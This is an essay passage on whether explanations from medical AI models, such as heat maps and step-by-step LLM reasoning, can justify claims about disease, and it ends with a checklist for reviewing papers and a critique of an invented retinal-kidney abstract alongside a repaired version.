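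Written explanations have helped more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases to diagnose, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

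The team suggests that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but its figures support this only in part. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% if the reasoning was wrong. When the diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis with little explanation (25.0% to 30.6%). Step-by-step reasoning was clearly safer only in comparison with a ranked list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which may account for part of the radiologists' gain.

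The most worrying result comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which tested AI labels given without explanations. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, each with a meaningless label from an AI system that marked half of them as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, and at the end they rated the drug from 0 to 100.

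| Drug | Correct rating | Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | Rating for "less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked equally well in both groups | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Did nothing | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The two rows are almost the same, although one drug worked and the other didn't. The label moved the ratings by about 20 points, while the drug's actual effect moved them by two to four. One reason may be that the physicians chose whom to treat. In the first experiment they gave the drug to 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without it in only about three. A researcher who tests only the hypotheses that a model's explanation suggests has the same problem, because they don't learn how often other hypotheses would have passed.

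The disease and the drug were both fictional, and the physicians may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system could have been reasonable under those conditions.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and good explanations were among the factors that helped. DHInsights (2026) reports a newer experiment with skin lesions in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Overall, there is good evidence that a plausible explanation does not reliably alert a busy clinician to a faulty model. None of these experiments tested specialists with months to study a proposed new sign, so they are weaker evidence about research teams.

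### Equally accurate models with different accounts

In a made-up example, two measurements of the retina, arteriole width and branching angle, each differ by 0.5 standard deviations between people with and without a disease. A network that uses only one of them, whichever it is, has an AUC of 0.64. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9 within each group, a network that averages them also has an AUC of 0.64 after rounding. Readers can't tell from the AUC whether a network uses width, angle or both, so three teams could publish three different explanations of equally good models.

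Each explanation could be right about its own network, and both measurements would pass a test in new patients. It would therefore be a mistake to train one network and present its feature as the only sign of the disease. Disagreement between networks is strong evidence that no single feature explains the signal, but it is hardly any evidence against an association between each feature and the disease.

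*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the deepest problem in the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity still appeared to track whether a review was positive.

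A correction for multiple tests would probably remove that result. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than the effect in a random network. It is harder still when several incompatible explanations fit the same trained network equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and estimating each explanation more precisely does not solve it. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits and intervening on the network to distinguish between them.

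The paper draws mostly on language models and includes no experiment with retrained medical networks. The earlier comparison of retrained chest X-ray networks, whose attribution maps differed considerably, helps fill that gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that even a single prediction can have contradictory explanations if researchers apply different methods to it.

### A poor source can still supply a good hypothesis

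Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which evidence supports or refutes it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody understands a network if scientists use it only to decide where to look and then establish the result by other means.

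Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, mentions Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin after a mould contaminated his bacteria. The accident gave Fleming an idea but played no part in the later evidence that penicillin works. Likewise, a misleading attribution map could prompt someone to measure the right vessel. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts exploratory work from its framework when its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

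Mengaldo still wants explanations to be accurate, reproducible and understandable before scientists build on them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, add that explanations must be testable, and they use scurvy to show why explanations are worth having. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured sailors of scurvy, but the remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, partly because people boiled the juice or stored it in copper. The failures made sense once chemists had identified vitamin C. An unexplained signal in a retinal photograph may likewise predict well for years and then fail with a new camera, and a correct explanation would help doctors anticipate the failure.

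The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a model's opacity limits understanding much less than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. Boge and Mosig describe one of her examples, Thomas Schelling's model of how cities become segregated. To understand segregation with this model, researchers need to know whether its rules match how people choose where to live, not how a programmer wrote the code.

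The philosophers Räz and Beisbart object that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and very strong evidence supports its predictions, but it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig largely agree. The objection seems right for outcome-trained models too, since good accuracy doesn't show that any named feature is linked to the outcome.

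### Where the reply fails

The distinction protects an explanation only while it remains a suggestion. If a paper reports that heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and concludes that the disease damages blood vessels, the maps are part of the justification, and all three premises apply. The same thing can happen after a successful test, if a team confirms the association claim and then treats the model claim as proved too.

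A poor source of hypotheses also makes the tests less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, the tests detect 80% of the true ones, and 5% of the false ones pass by chance.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

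A hypothesis from the worst source is still probably false after it passes a test. Finding each true hypothesis from that source takes 125 tests, compared with 2.5 for the best source. The origin of a hypothesis therefore affects how far a reader should believe it after one positive test. More testing can make up for a poor source. If every hypothesis that passed in the last row faced a second, independent test of the same quality, 72% of those that passed again would be true.

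A source of hypotheses can also be biased towards familiar signs, as the choice of StylEx attributes may have been. Hypotheses about familiar signs may pass most of their tests, but doctors may learn very little from them. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a method finds new signs.

### Questions to ask of a paper

The first test is whether anyone can measure the feature without the model. The paper should either give a formula or give a scoring rule and report how well independent raters agreed when using it. The measurement can rely on software that traces vessels, but not on software trained to predict the same outcome, because that software may detect the outcome through some other feature.

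The next step is to find out when the team fixed the hypothesis. A dated, public plan is the best evidence, and a locked dataset also helps. The phrase "held-out data" is not enough, because the researchers may have looked through the held-out patients' heat maps for ideas.

Readers can next look for a result that would have refuted the claim. If the paper doesn't state one, they can imagine the opposite finding and reread the discussion to see whether it would fit that finding equally well.

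The fourth check is to rerun the explanation method on other networks. A network trained on shuffled labels should not produce the same story, and a network retrained on the correct labels should. One shuffled network is too few. If the real network shows a stronger effect than all of B comparison networks, the smallest possible P value is

1 / (B + 1)

which is 0.5 for one network and 0.048 for 20. Training 20 image networks can be expensive, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists cheaper comparisons, such as randomising one block of a trained network. None of them will expose a confounder, because a retrained network will usually find the same confounder again.

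The final check is how much the feature adds to markers that doctors already have. This means comparing a prediction from age, sex and the usual tests with one that also uses the feature. The feature's AUC alone is weak evidence that it adds anything, since the feature may only reflect age.

These failures differ in seriousness. A claim isn't yet testable if it has no independent measurement or if no result could refute it. A hypothesis formed after seeing the data may be a good one, but it still needs a test. If retrained networks disagree, the hypothesis doesn't explain the signal in general, though the feature may still be associated with the disease. A feature that adds nothing to known markers can still be real.

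### An invented abstract and a repaired version

The following abstract is invented:

> A neural network trained on 60,000 retinal photographs predicted rapid loss of kidney function within five years, with an AUC of 0.74 in held-out patients. Three ophthalmologists reviewed attribution maps from 100 of these patients and found the retinal veins highlighted in 87. Generated images confirmed that the shape of the veins changed as predicted risk rose. Kidney disease damages small vessels throughout the body. Abnormal retinal veins are therefore an early sign of kidney damage, and the model's reasoning is biologically sound.

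Only the first sentence reports a proper test, which was of the network's accuracy. "Abnormal" could mean wider, narrower or more twisted, so another hospital would not know what to measure. The team found the pattern in the held-out patients and had no others left to test it on. If the maps had highlighted the optic disc instead, the team could have explained that too, because kidney disease raises blood pressure and very high pressure can make the disc swell.

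The figure of 87 also lacks a comparison, such as maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. The abstract doesn't report how well age, diabetes and routine kidney tests predict the same outcome. Its last sentence uses the explanation as evidence about both the patients and the model. The veins may well be a real sign, but the study only suggests that they are.

A repaired version needs new patients as well as new wording:

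Images generated from a network that predicts rapid loss of kidney function suggested that high-risk patients have more twisted retinal veins. Images from each of five retrained networks showed the same change, and it was larger than in images from any of 20 networks trained on shuffled labels. Before opening the records of 6,000 new patients with diabetes at two other hospitals, the team registered one hypothesis, that twist would be greater in patients who lost at least 40% of their kidney function within five years. Twist is the length of a vein divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, averaged over the four largest veins. The hypothesis would fail if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay below 0.2 standard deviations. In the 480 patients who lost that much function, twist was 0.25 standard deviations greater (0.16 to 0.34) after adjustment for age, sex,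 blood pressure, blood sugar and routine kidney tests. Adding twist to those markers raised the AUC from 0.800 to 0.805. Twist alone had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the network. The study does not show whether kidney disease twists the veins.

This version is less exciting, but it reports a hypothesis that could have failed. If there were no real difference, a study of this size would reject the hypothesis about 99% of the time. The improvement of 0.005 is too small to change anyone's treatment. Twist achieves about a third of the network's above-chance performance, so most of the signal remains unexplained.

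If most of the patients who lost kidney function came from one hospital, and its camera distorted the edges of the photograph, their veins could look more twisted than they are. Comparing patients within each hospital would settle whether the camera explains the difference.
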